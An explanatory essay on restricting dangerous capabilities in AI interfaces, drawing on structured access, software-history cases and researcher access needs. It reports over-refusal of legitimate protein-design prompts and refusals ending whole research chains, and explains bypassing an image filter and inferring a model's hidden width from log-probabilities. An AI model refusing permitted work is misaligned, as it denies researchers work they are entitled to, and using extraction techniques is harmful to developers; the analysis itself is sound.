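# Restricting dangerous capabilities in AI interfaces while keeping them useful for research

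## What does it mean to restrict a capability in an interface?

A capability restriction is a limit that the developer of an AI model or software platform sets on what other people can do with it. Developers may remove a function for everyone or limit it to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. The restrictions in dispute in 2026 mostly concern cybersecurity, biology and AI research, where researchers often need the same functions that would help an attacker.

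Developers usually build such limits into an interface, the set of functions through which a person or program can use a system without having a copy of it. Programmers call this an API (application programming interface). A language model's weights are a file of numbers produced by training. Anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, alter it and share it. Someone with only the interface can send requests to a machine the developer controls and receive answers, but doesn't receive the file.

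Some developers publish the file, which makes the model an open-weight model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) finds that this gives more people access and lets them adapt the model much further. They can also run it on their own hardware without sending data to anyone, which matters to a hospital with confidential records. But the developer can no longer withdraw the model or see what people do with it, and a restriction depends on being able to do both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes an early case, the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose first versions had a safety filter that users could switch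 off with trivial effort.

### Dual use

If dangerous functions had no other purpose, developers could simply delete them. Most are dual-use: they serve legitimate and harmful ends alike.

The security example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), in which a user asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer can send this request to fix the vulnerabilities, and an intruder can send the same words to break in, so the wording doesn't distinguish them. OpenAI concedes in the same announcement that restrictions meant to prevent harm have created friction for people working in good faith.

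The standard example in biology and neighbouring chemistry is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers had it seek toxicity instead, and within hours it produced more than 40,000 candidate toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents. These predictions are still a long way from a weapon, since somebody would have to make the substance and spread it. Drug developers also need to know what poisons a cell so that they can make medicines that don't. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a system able to identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy, and warns that broad suppression could impede medicine and defensive research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that safeguards should concentrate on the abilities that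 lead to large-scale harm, because a biological sequence is not dangerous merely because it is novel.

### Structured access

Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach. For some years before that, a laboratory with a powerful dual-use model had seemed to have two options. It could publish the model and lose control of it, or keep the model to itself, which prevented outsiders from benefiting from it or studying its faults.

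Shevlane points out that the same idea is used outside AI. Some biological laboratories print DNA sequences to order, mostly for researchers. A customer could in principle want the material for a weapon, so the laboratory screens each order, and it never has to hand over the printer. An AI model can be handled the same way because it is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the file. Publishing only part of the file does not limit people to the good uses. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so a user could get either nothing out of it or everything, including the offensive text.

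Structured access has two aims. The first is to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm. Shevlane calls the means of doing this "use controls", which are rules about who may use the system and for what, and limits built into the software. The second is to prevent users from undoing those controls by modifying or reproducing the model. The first aim achieves little without the second, because a user who has the weights can train a dangerous skill back into a model that was trained to avoid it. A user without the weights may still try distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers until it has similar abilities. A quota on requests is one defence against this.

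Both aims are easier to meet when the model runs in the cloud, on the developer's servers. The user then has no copy to tamper with, and the developer can watch how people use the service and cut off those who break the rules. The developer can also draw distinctions that would be very hard to build into a model. For example, a company that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, but it would lose every other medical use. It could instead vet its customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. A technology's full effects tend to show only after it has spread too far to recall, but the developer of a cloud service can still narrow or withdraw a function that turns out badly. Shevlane allows that some systems have to run locally, such as self-driving cars, which cannot count on a good connection. He describes techniques for protecting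 a model on the user's own machine, but he considers this difficult.

Shevlane's early example in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI opened to approved users through an API in June 2020. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model: the service would bring in money, the model was too large for most people to run, and an interface would let the company respond to misuse it could not foresee. Every application built on GPT-3 had to pass a review before going live. Shevlane reports that the rules classed some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), forbade others (spam), and left a third group, such as writing social media posts, to be judged case by case. OpenAI later added fine-tuning (training the model further on the user's own data) and embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning). Shevlane took these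 additions as a sign that researchers could learn a good deal about a model without having a copy of it.

OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to choose an API, so we can infer little from that choice about how much weight it gave to safety. Kapoor and colleagues object to the assumption that closed release is intrinsically safer, since the safeguards on an API can fail too. Limits on access also stop working if someone steals the weights, which is why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, combines them with measures to prevent theft.

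### Four things a developer can restrict

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, lists twenty measures, from blocking a single user to cutting the power at a data centre. Apart from rate limits and outright shutdown, most restrict one of four things.

- Functions: the developer withholds an operation, such as fine-tuning or log-probabilities (the numbers that give how likely the model held each possible next word or word fragment to be).
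- Subjects: the operations remain, but requests on a topic such as virology get no answer, often because a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers, has blocked them.
- Users: the developer vets people and opens to some of them what stays closed to the public, an arrangement known as trusted access.
- Actions: the model may answer questions but may not do certain things, such as reach the internet or operate other programs.

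Each kind of restriction has a different weakness. Withholding a function requires no judgement about anyone's intentions, so it affects everyone who used the function. A limit on a subject leaves other topics available, but a person or program has to decide what belongs to the subject and will sometimes be wrong. Vetting means judging the user instead of the request, and the user may lack the institutional papers the developer wants to see. A limit on the model's actions doesn't stop people from using its knowledge to carry out the steps by hand.

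Developers can combine the four. *Deployment Corrections* gives the example of letting external auditors keep the right to fine-tune a model after everyone else has lost it. Anderljung and Hazell's proposal for drug-discovery models combines a limit on a subject with an exception for certain users. The interface would suppress compounds above some threshold of predicted toxicity, and researchers who need those compounds to develop countermeasures could apply for approval.

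### Expressive power

How much a restriction takes away depends on the interface's expressive power, meaning the range of tasks it lets a user carry out. An interface with few functions can have great expressive power. GPT-3's interface at its launch did little more than accept and return text, yet OpenAI could invite people to try it on virtually any task in English. A developer could also use that interface to build a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics, which would have the same model behind it but a small fraction of the expressive power. OpenAI's reviewers asked how open-ended a proposed application was, reasoning that applications which produce large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts are especially easy to misuse.

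Removing one function from an interface can rule out many tasks, because tasks share functions and a task fails if it lacks any function it needs. Suppose an assistant can read the user's files, run code, and fetch pages from the internet. A task may need any one, any two, or all three of these functions, which makes seven combinations. Without internet access, three remain (files, code, and files with code). The assistant can no longer check whether the references in a manuscript exist, download a public dataset and analyse it, or compare the software on a machine with a published list of known flaws. These tasks are lost even if nobody judged them dangerous. With ten functions, removing one reduces the number of combinations from 1,023 to 511. These figures are an upper bound on the variety lost, because many combinations do not correspond to anything people want to do.

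Limits on subjects can have the same effect on long chains of work. In protein design, a language model may now direct a series of specialised programs that predict a structure, design a sequence for it and simulate the result. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, observe that a refusal at any step ends the whole chain. The researcher then gets no finished design, rather than a slightly worse one.

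If users can combine the remaining functions to do what the one the developer removed did, however, then removing it prevents very little and makes the interface somewhat less convenient for honest users.

### The trade-off

A restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents, counting only what the user could not have got elsewhere, outweighs the legitimate work it costs. Anderljung and Hazell call the comparison the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and break it into two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the uses. The targetedness ratio compares how hard the restriction hits each. (Their verbal definition of the second ratio is upside down relative to their formula; the formula is the version that fits their argument.) Multiplied out, the comparison reads:

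(misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses blocked) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a blocked use)

A result above one means that the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 100,000 legitimate requests on a sensitive subject and 10 malicious ones, and that a filter blocks nine of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. The filter then stops 9 misuses and 1,000 legitimate requests. If blocking a request prevents all the harm or good it would have done, the filter is worthwhile only when the average misuse does more than about 111 times as much harm as the average legitimate request does good. A step towards a pandemic easily exceeds that threshold, but one more spam email probably doesn't.

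If six of the nine blocked users could have found the same help with a search engine, the filter has prevented only three misuses, and the bar rises to 333. A tool's uplift is what it adds to a person's ability beyond other available means, and its marginal risk is the extra danger to society that results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk. The harm to blocked researchers should be discounted in the same way, since a researcher may be able to switch easily to another model.

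Neither side is easy to measure. Prevented misuse can't be counted, and a developer who blocks a request seldom learns who sent it or what that person did next. Forecasts are not much help either. After two years of running its API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of the dangers of open-weight models and found that six left out part of what an estimate of marginal risk requires, such as the risk that already existed or the defences already in place. They added that this did not make the studies wrong.

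Estimates also become outdated quickly. In early 2024 the same researchers judged that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. Two years later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described AI agents that find previously unknown flaws. It also described developers that had added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. For most risks, however, it found limited systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are.

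Weidener and colleagues say there was no shared evidence for comparing how models refuse legitimate biology requests. In May 2026 they gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, and the rates of outright refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. How much a restriction hinders a biologist therefore depends heavily on whose interface she uses. Refusal counts measure this loss only roughly, because one refused researcher may reword the question and continue while another gives up the project. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech, and had to use a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output. A researcher who knows this in advance and has no unfiltered model to use does not send the request, so the loss is not logged.

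## What happened when programming interfaces lost dangerous functions?

Operating systems, programming languages and web browsers offered dangerous functions long before AI models did, and their maintainers sometimes removed those functions. Much of the argument took place on public mailing lists, so readers can see who objected and how each dispute ended.

### Least privilege

The usual justification for such limits is the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) still taught it. A program that cannot delete files will not delete them by accident. If somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

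The same paper also describes fail-safe defaults, the principle that a system should deny access unless there is a reason to grant it. When such a system makes a mistake, it usually locks out someone with a right to enter, and that person complains. A system that works from a list of forbidden things tends to let in someone it should have kept out, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

Least privilege depends on knowing what the job is. A company can work out what its payroll program needs, but the maker of a programming language or browser serves millions of jobs it doesn't know about, so it can't know how many of them need a function it removes.

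### gets() and Rust's unsafe

The C language's gets() function reads a line of text, typically from the keyboard, and stores it in a block of memory set aside by the programmer. The programmer cannot specify the block's size. If the line is too long, gets() keeps writing into the memory beyond the block, and an attacker who chooses the text carefully can take control of the program. The Linux manual page reproduced in Courier's *gets* reports that attackers have used the function to break into systems. According to cppreference, a programmers' reference site, gets() is safe only where something else limits what can arrive as input.

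The replacement, fgets(), takes the size as an argument:

```c
char name[16];

gets(name);                        /* no limit: a long line overruns name */
fgets(name, sizeof name, stdin);   /* stores at most 15 characters and an end mark */
```

fgets() keeps the line break at the end of the text and gets() drops it, but correcting for this takes a line or two of code. Stoughton (2009), in *On The Removal of gets()*, proposed deleting gets() from the next C standard, which appeared in 2011 as C11. The standards committee had already marked the function obsolete. Stoughton wrote that almost no production code still used it and that it survived mainly in test suites, so few people had a reason to object. He also noted that suppliers of compilers and libraries could keep providing it for old code. The GNU C Library, which most Linux systems use, does this by making gets() available only to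 programmers who explicitly request an old version of the standard (Sourceware, 2016).

Rust, a newer language designed to prevent this kind of memory error, took another course with its own dangerous operations. Its compiler normally rejects a program unless it can establish that every use of memory is valid. Some programs can't pass that test however carefully someone writes them. The compiler has no means of knowing, for example, that a certain address belongs to a network card. Rust therefore keeps the dangerous operations and makes the programmer put them in a block with the word "unsafe" in front:

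```rust
let numbers = [10, 20, 30];
let p = numbers.as_ptr();              // the address of the first number
let second = unsafe { *p.add(1) };     // read the number after it, unchecked
```

This program is correct because the list has a second number, but the compiler would reject it without the word `unsafe`. If the programmer changed the 1 to 1000, the program would still compile and would read memory outside the list. The ordinary way to get the same number, `numbers[1]`, checks that the position is within the list, so most programmers seldom need `unsafe`. The language's official handbook lists five operations that require it, and the compiler's other checks stay on inside an `unsafe` block.

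Rust programmers have complained more about colleagues who write "unsafe" too often than about having to write it themselves. In January 2020 the lead developer of Actix Web, a popular framework for building web services, left the project after a public dispute about its unsafe code. Projects can also forbid the keyword in their own code. The keyword helps auditors by reducing the number of places they have to look when something goes wrong, which is a benefit Saltzer and Schroeder wanted from least privilege.

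Requiring programmers to mark code "unsafe" does nothing to stop a malicious programmer, who can type the word like anyone else. The requirement is meant to prevent mistakes, as was the removal of gets(). Both restrictions protect the programmers they limit, which probably made them easier to accept.

### rexec

Python's rexec module was itself a safeguard. It let a trusted program run somebody else's code inside what *Restricted Execution*, the old Python documentation, calls a "padded cell". The trusted program controlled what that code could access. For example, it could replace Python's function for opening files with one of the same name that only allowed reading, and only from a single directory.

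Python's rexec module had security holes. In August 2002 Python's creator, van Rossum (2002), in *Security hole in rexec?*, was already advising other developers not to trust it. One correspondent objected that it was a very bad idea to tell developers this while the public documentation still presented the module as safe. By December van Rossum (2002), in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, was inclined to remove it. He feared that someone would trust it with real data and suffer a break-in. He also doubted that anyone could fix the holes as fast as new versions of Python opened them, and suggested that those who wanted a secure Python start a separate project. A month later van Rossum (2003), in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, announced that he would disable the module because its developers lacked the resources to fix it.

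The people who depended on rexec included users of the PostgreSQL database. Its PL/Python feature let them write Python functions that ran inside the database server, and rexec was supposed to keep those functions away from the rest of the machine. Reifschneider warned the database's developers in May 2003, in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*. One of them, Tom Lane, asked whether anybody was offering a substitute, and Van Rossum replied that nobody had volunteered to write one. Lane objected that PL/Python would become much less useful, since few administrators want to give ordinary users full control of the system. Van Rossum answered that those administrators shouldn't trust rexec either, and that he preferred to be open about having no secure mode. Lane accepted this. Another user welcomed the change because his group trusted one another and wanted the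 file access that rexec had denied them.

PostgreSQL kept PL/Python but reclassified it as an untrusted language, so only administrators can create functions in it. Python 3 dropped rexec, according to Python's *rexec*. Lane's users lost a feature, but the protection that had made it seem safe was already gone.

### SharedArrayBuffer

In July 2017 Chrome introduced SharedArrayBuffer, which lets parts of a web page's program running at the same time share one block of memory instead of sending each other copies. Six months later researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. It discards the results if the guess was wrong, but traces remain in a small, fast memory called the cache. A program with a precise enough clock can use those traces to work out data it isn't allowed to read, such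 as the contents of a banking page open in another tab.

Browsers gave web pages only coarse clocks, but pages could use SharedArrayBuffer to build one accurate to about a billionth of a second. According to V8, the team behind Chrome's JavaScript engine, the browser makers consulted one another and then took the "unprecedented step" of disabling the function in every browser. In *Mitigations landing for new class of timing attack* (2018), Mozilla called this a partial, short-term measure and hoped to restore the function, which was important to the web. For Microsoft's Edge browser, Hazen (2018) promised to reconsider once the company was confident that attackers could not use it. The browsers also made their built-in clocks coarser, and Chrome's went from 5 microseconds to 100.

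V8's researchers soon found that attacks could also succeed with coarse clocks. They tried to close the leak in the code that the engine generates, but one method made programs two to three times slower, and they judged that no set of software fixes would cover every leak. The only effective remedy was to keep each site's data in a separate process, so that hostile code couldn't reach other sites' data. Chrome's developers had been working towards this for years for other reasons, and in July 2018 they brought SharedArrayBuffer back on desktop computers, but not on mobile devices, which couldn't run the extra processes.

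This protection still had gaps, and the browser makers agreed on a stricter condition. Chrome for Developers' *SharedArrayBuffer updates in Android Chrome 88 and Desktop Chrome 92* explains that a page may use the function if it first gives up the ability to load material from other sites without their consent. Firefox restored SharedArrayBuffer on these terms in July 2020, and Chrome for Android followed in early 2021. Later that year, desktop Chrome applied the same terms to pages that had been using the function freely.

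This time, developers objected. In 2021 the Chromium project, which builds the software Chrome is based on, reported a lot of feedback that isolation was hard and sometimes impossible to adopt. Many pages depend on login windows, payment pop-ups or embedded frames from other companies, and those companies have to cooperate. Chromium offered such sites a temporary exemption and repeatedly extended it. Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* (2025) requested a sixth extension because Google Earth was still not ready, although the fifth was supposed to be the last. In April 2026 another developer asked for more time because about a fifth of the company's clients had not adapted their sites.

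Meanwhile the condition has become easier to meet. *Document Isolation Policy* (Lamy, 2025) introduced a way for a page to isolate itself without imposing requirements on the pages embedded in it. WordPress adopted it for version 7.0 because the older method had broken embedded content (adamsilverstein, *Use Document-Isolation-Policy for cross-origin isolation on Chromium 137+*).

The benefit of these defences is hard to measure. Looking back, V8's developers knew of no Spectre attacks outside research and tinkering. The defences may have worked, or attackers may have had easier methods. The developers ranked several ordinary kinds of bug as much worse.

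### Raw sockets in Windows XP

When a program sends data over a network, the operating system normally writes the header of each packet, which includes the sender's address. A raw socket lets the program write the header itself. Nmap, a free scanner that administrators use to find which machines and services on a network accept connections, relied on raw sockets. Attackers can use raw sockets to forge the sender's address on the packets they send in a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic.

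Microsoft argued both for and against removing dangerous functions. When a small firm, Gibson Research, warned that raw sockets in Windows XP would help attackers, Microsoft's *Hostile Code, not the Windows XP Socket Implementation* dismissed the claim. It argued that Linux and other systems already had raw sockets without the predicted explosion of attacks, and that an attacker who could run code on someone's machine could also install any network function the machine lacked.

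In August 2004, Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2, an update that stopped programs from sending TCP packets (which carry most web and email traffic) through raw sockets. It also blocked UDP packets with false sender addresses and slowed outgoing connection attempts. Heise's *Flaws in SP2 security features, part II* quotes Microsoft as saying the changes were meant to limit denial-of-service attacks and forged packets.

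Most of the network scanner Nmap stopped working when Windows XP SP2 restricted a function it relied on. In *Windows XP SP2 incompatible with Nmap*, Nmap's creator Fyodor (2004) quoted Microsoft's explanation that it had surveyed applications and found that only people writing attack tools used the function. Microsoft recommended Nmap on its website, so the survey had either missed the program or counted it as an attack tool. Volunteers produced a fix within 24 hours. Two weeks later, in *Windows XP SP2*, Fyodor (2004) announced a version that worked despite most of the new limits, though only on Ethernet networks. He argued that attackers would get past the limits just as quickly or use another operating system, so the burden would fall on legitimate users.

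In April 2005 Microsoft tightened its limit on raw sockets through a security update, so users had to choose between keeping raw sockets and being protected from a serious flaw. Fyodor (2005), in *Microsoft Tightens the Noose on Raw Sockets*, noted that the function still worked in Windows Server 2003, which cost $1,019, while Windows XP Professional cost $299.99. He accused Microsoft of breaking a product that people had paid for and charging them more to get the function back. According to daria42 in *Microsoft States Full TCP/IP Too Dangerous*, Microsoft answered that full support would make denial-of-service attacks "entirely too trivial".

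That answer is easier to defend than Fyodor allowed. Nmap's quick recovery shows what a skilled team could do, but a limit that experts overcome in a day may still hinder less skilled attackers. The price difference is also weak evidence of motive, because anyone who only wanted to scan a network could install Linux for free. Still, Microsoft had made the strongest argument against the limit a few years earlier. Later desktop versions of Windows kept the restriction, while server editions were exempt, and Nmap's developers kept their Ethernet-only solution.

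### Manifest V3

Google's dispute with the makers of ad blockers concerned browser extensions, small programs that users add to Chrome. Under Manifest V2, the older rules for extensions, a function called webRequest let an extension pause each request before the browser sent it, examine it, and cancel or change it. Ad blockers used this to stop advertisements and tracking programs from loading. A malicious extension could use it to monitor a person's browsing or redirect them to a fake page.

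In late 2018 Google published plans for Manifest V3, which stops ordinary extensions from using webRequest to block requests. They use declarativeNetRequest instead. An extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, such as "block anything from this address", and Chrome applies them, so the extension can block a request without seeing it.

Raymond Hill, who develops the ad blocker uBlock Origin, wrote in January 2019 that his extension could not survive on those terms. It used its own methods to decide what to block, while the new function allowed only the kinds of rule Google had chosen to support. The function also capped the number of rules at 30,000, which Hill considered too few for even one widely used filter list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, disputed the security argument, saying that extensions could still use webRequest to observe traffic, so the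 change would do little to stop spying.

Google replied in June 2019 that it wanted to make ad blockers safer, not destroy them. It said that 42% of the malicious extensions it had found since January 2018 used webRequest, and it promised to raise the cap to 150,000 rules, shared across all of a user's extensions. The 42% figure is limited evidence for the change because it doesn't show how many of those extensions needed the power to block, the only part of webRequest that Google proposed to remove.

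Google kept the blocking function for extensions that an organisation's administrators install on its computers. Mozilla kept it for everyone in Firefox. Chrome's developers phased out Manifest V2 in 2024 and 2025, and Hill now offers Chrome users uBlock Origin Lite, which he describes as less capable than the original. Chrome users can still block ads, but developers must now wait for Google to add any new blocking methods.

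Google's parent company earns most of its revenue from advertising, which gave critics a reason to doubt every technical argument Google made. That doesn't prove Google acted to protect this revenue, and a company determined to stop ad blockers probably wouldn't have raised the cap.

### Comparing the six cases

| Function | Adequate substitute? | Marked way for experts? | Commercial interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
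| gets() | Yes, fgets() | Yes, by requesting an old standard | None apparent |
| Rust's unsafe operations | Yes, for most code | Yes, the keyword | None apparent |
| rexec | No | No | None apparent |
| SharedArrayBuffer | No | None at first; later, isolated pages | None apparent; rival firms acted together |
| Raw sockets | None from Microsoft | Only in the dearer server edition | Alleged |
| Blocking webRequest | Partial and disputed | Only for extensions that administrators install | Yes, advertising |

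The cases at the top and bottom of the table fit a pattern. Programmers accepted the limits on gets() and on Rust's unsafe operations, where they had a good substitute, a marked way to reach the old function, and no reason to suspect the people in charge. The restrictions on raw sockets and webRequest fell well short on all three, and developers who relied on those functions fought the changes for years.

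Rexec and SharedArrayBuffer don't fit this pattern. Rexec had neither a substitute nor a marked exception, yet its users gave in after a short exchange of messages. Van Rossum had admitted that the safeguard didn't work and that he couldn't repair it, so there was little to argue about. Browser makers also removed SharedArrayBuffer overnight without a replacement. Researchers had shown that the danger was real, every major browser maker acted at once, and Mozilla and Microsoft both said the function might return. The longer struggle began when it came back with conditions that some sites couldn't meet. A marked exception is of little use to people who can't qualify for it, a problem that also arises when AI developers vet users before giving them access to restricted models.

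Manifest V3 shows that a substitute does little to resolve a dispute if the two sides disagree about what it has to do. Google judged declarativeNetRequest by whether it could block advertisements, while Hill judged it by whether he could keep improving how he blocked them. Six well-known disputes are too few to separate the effects of the three conditions, especially since all three were missing in the two most bitter disputes.

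### Functions and subjects

A compiler can tell with certainty whether a program calls a removed function such as gets(), and a programmer can find every affected line before the change takes effect. However, removing a function may prevent only part of the harm. Browser makers could switch off SharedArrayBuffer completely, but attackers could still use other clocks.

An AI developer who wants to restrict a subject such as virology or hacking has no list of all the sentences that belong to it, and the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose. The developer could follow the principle of fail-safe defaults and allow only approved kinds of request, but nobody can list in advance everything that a general-purpose assistant ought to answer. The developer has to look for dangerous requests instead, and will miss some without knowing it and block some harmless ones. A biologist can't search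 her future questions for the ones that will be blocked, as a C programmer can search a program for calls to gets().

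## Which model functions do researchers need, and which have been withheld?

Some limits on AI models resemble the removal of gets() in that the developer withholds an operation from everyone, whatever their purpose. Many of these operations matter far more to someone studying the model itself than to someone who wants a letter drafted. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to establish which operations researchers need and what work doesn't get done without them.

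### What researchers ask for

Bucknall and Trager first read 66 papers on AI safety. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published 30 of them since 2020, and the other 36 cited papers already in the collection. For each paper, they noted which model the researchers had studied, how the researchers had accessed it and what they had done with it. They then interviewed 12 researchers who differed in seniority, field and employer.

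Company researchers used only their own models in 26 of their 37 papers. Academics did so in just one of their 18 papers, while ten used open-weight models and five used an API. The search started from company publications, so these proportions may not hold for AI research as a whole. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making a model act as its users or developers intend) or the 25 on interpretability (trying to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings) relied on an API alone.

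The interviews give some idea of which projects researchers gave up, which published papers can't show. Seven of the 12 researchers, all based mainly at universities, said that a lack of suitable access could decide whether they took up a project. One wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning, which was impossible without a practical way to fine-tune them. Another described work on variable binding, in which a user tells the model to let x and y stand for certain words and then keeps using x and y. GPT-4 had little trouble with this, but the open-weight models of the time struggled, so it seemed hardly worth studying the mechanism in them. Open-weight models have improved greatly since 2023, but researchers with a question about a particular closed model still have to use that model.

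Bucknall and Trager distinguish five kinds of access: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and obtaining related material such as training data. They also ask developers to keep old versions of models available.

| Access | What it lets a researcher do | Work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically and collect the answers | Most tests of abilities and behaviour |
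| Log-probabilities | See how likely the model held each possible next token (word or word fragment) to be | Measuring how well a model predicts text; research on robustness |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Most alignment research; finding abilities that show only after extra training |
| Internals | Read and change activations and weights | Interpretability |
| Stable old versions | Return to a model after its successor appears | Repeating experiments; comparing generations |
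| Model families | Compare versions that differ in size or in later training | Finding out what size or safety training changes |

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer between the prompt and the answer. A researcher who can change them might set those in one part of the model to zero, rerun the prompt and see which behaviour disappears.

Model families matter because developers normally train a model first to predict text, then to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. By comparing the two versions, a researcher can see which behaviour came from the later training. Bucknall and Trager cite a team that gave up comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a relative trained to follow instructions, because the team couldn't tell whether that training was the only difference. Another author attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication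 that the model had apparently never been trained that way. A developer that secretly limited answers about AI development would spoil experiments in the same way.

Interviewees said that sampling was enough for many tests of behaviour in 2023, although a large experiment could cost more than a university group could afford. One expected more comprehensive tests to become important as models grew more capable and people worried about more kinds of bad behaviour. Interpretability research needed the most access, but most of it used very small models because its methods were too immature for the largest ones.

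Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build separate research APIs. Each researcher would get the least access their project needed, and only those who had earned more trust would get more sensitive access. A board independent of the company's own research could decide each case. This is the principle of least privilege again, but unlike in the browser and operating-system disputes, the developer doesn't have to guess what the access is for, because researchers explain that when they apply. The developer still has to decide what counts as research and who deserves trust, and Bucknall and Trager concede that these are hard questions of fairness.

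### How much an auditor needs to see

Auditors check a developer's claims rather than pursue their own questions, so the depth of their access affects how far other people can rely on their findings. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only send queries and read the answers. They compare it with two deeper kinds. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result). What they call outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

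An auditor who can only query a model will find only the failures that her prompts happen to trigger. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million ordinary prompts. If she sends 10,000 such prompts, she has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would produce it about 100 times. With white-box access, she can search for the inputs that cause the failure, or fine-tune the model to test for abilities it normally doesn't show. She may also learn where to look from the developer's records.

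*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access only as a minimum. Queries give evidence about the system people actually use, the same test works on models of quite different design, and leaks are less likely than with deeper access. These points are compatible with the view of Casper and his colleagues, who consider such evidence useful but insufficient. They also propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to reduce the security risk of deeper access.

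Neither position settles which functions a developer can safely offer to whom. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, complain that these decisions rest largely on theoretical risks and benefits because hardly anyone has measured them. They want evaluators to test the same model under different kinds of access to learn, for instance, whether fine-tuning raises its score on a test of harmful abilities and whether seeing its internal reasoning makes its safeguards easier to defeat. Companies would then publish the conditions under which they would open or withdraw a function.

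Kembery and colleagues also warn against treating kinds of access as separate, since access to one component of a model may let a user learn about another. Log-probabilities turned out to be an example.

### Log-probabilities and logit bias

Researchers use log-probabilities to measure how well a model predicts a text. Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. Raising 2 to the power of that average gives a perplexity of 4, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

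A related function, logit bias, lets users add a number to a chosen token's logit, the score a model gives each token in its vocabulary before converting the scores into probabilities. Researchers have used logit bias to keep a model's output within set constraints and to imitate the effect of fine-tuning.

The scores also contain information about the model's construction. Just before it picks a token, the model has reduced everything it has read to a list of *h* numbers, its hidden state. It multiplies this list by a matrix **W**, which has a row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary and *h* columns:

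scores = **W** × hidden state

The number *h* is the model's hidden width. For example, a toy model with *V* = 5 and *h* = 2 could produce the hidden states (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 5) from three prompts.

| Token | Row of **W** | Scores for prompt A, state (3, 1) | Scores for prompt B, state (1, 2) | Scores for prompt C, state (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
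| 3 | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | −5 |

Each prompt yields five scores, but C's scores are exactly three times B's minus A's. The scores for any further prompt will also be some multiple of A's plus some multiple of B's, because each prompt's scores are computed from only two numbers. Someone who sees only the scores can therefore tell that *h* is 2. Geometrically, the scores all lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet within a five-dimensional space.

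The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. In general, if **S** holds the scores for *n* prompts and **H** the hidden states, then **S** = **WH**, and the rank of **S** cannot exceed *h*. With enough varied prompts, it normally equals *h*. Log-probabilities are the same scores with one constant subtracted for each prompt, which raises the rank by at most one. In real models, *V* is much larger than *h*. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the first models in Meta's open-weight LLaMA family had hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

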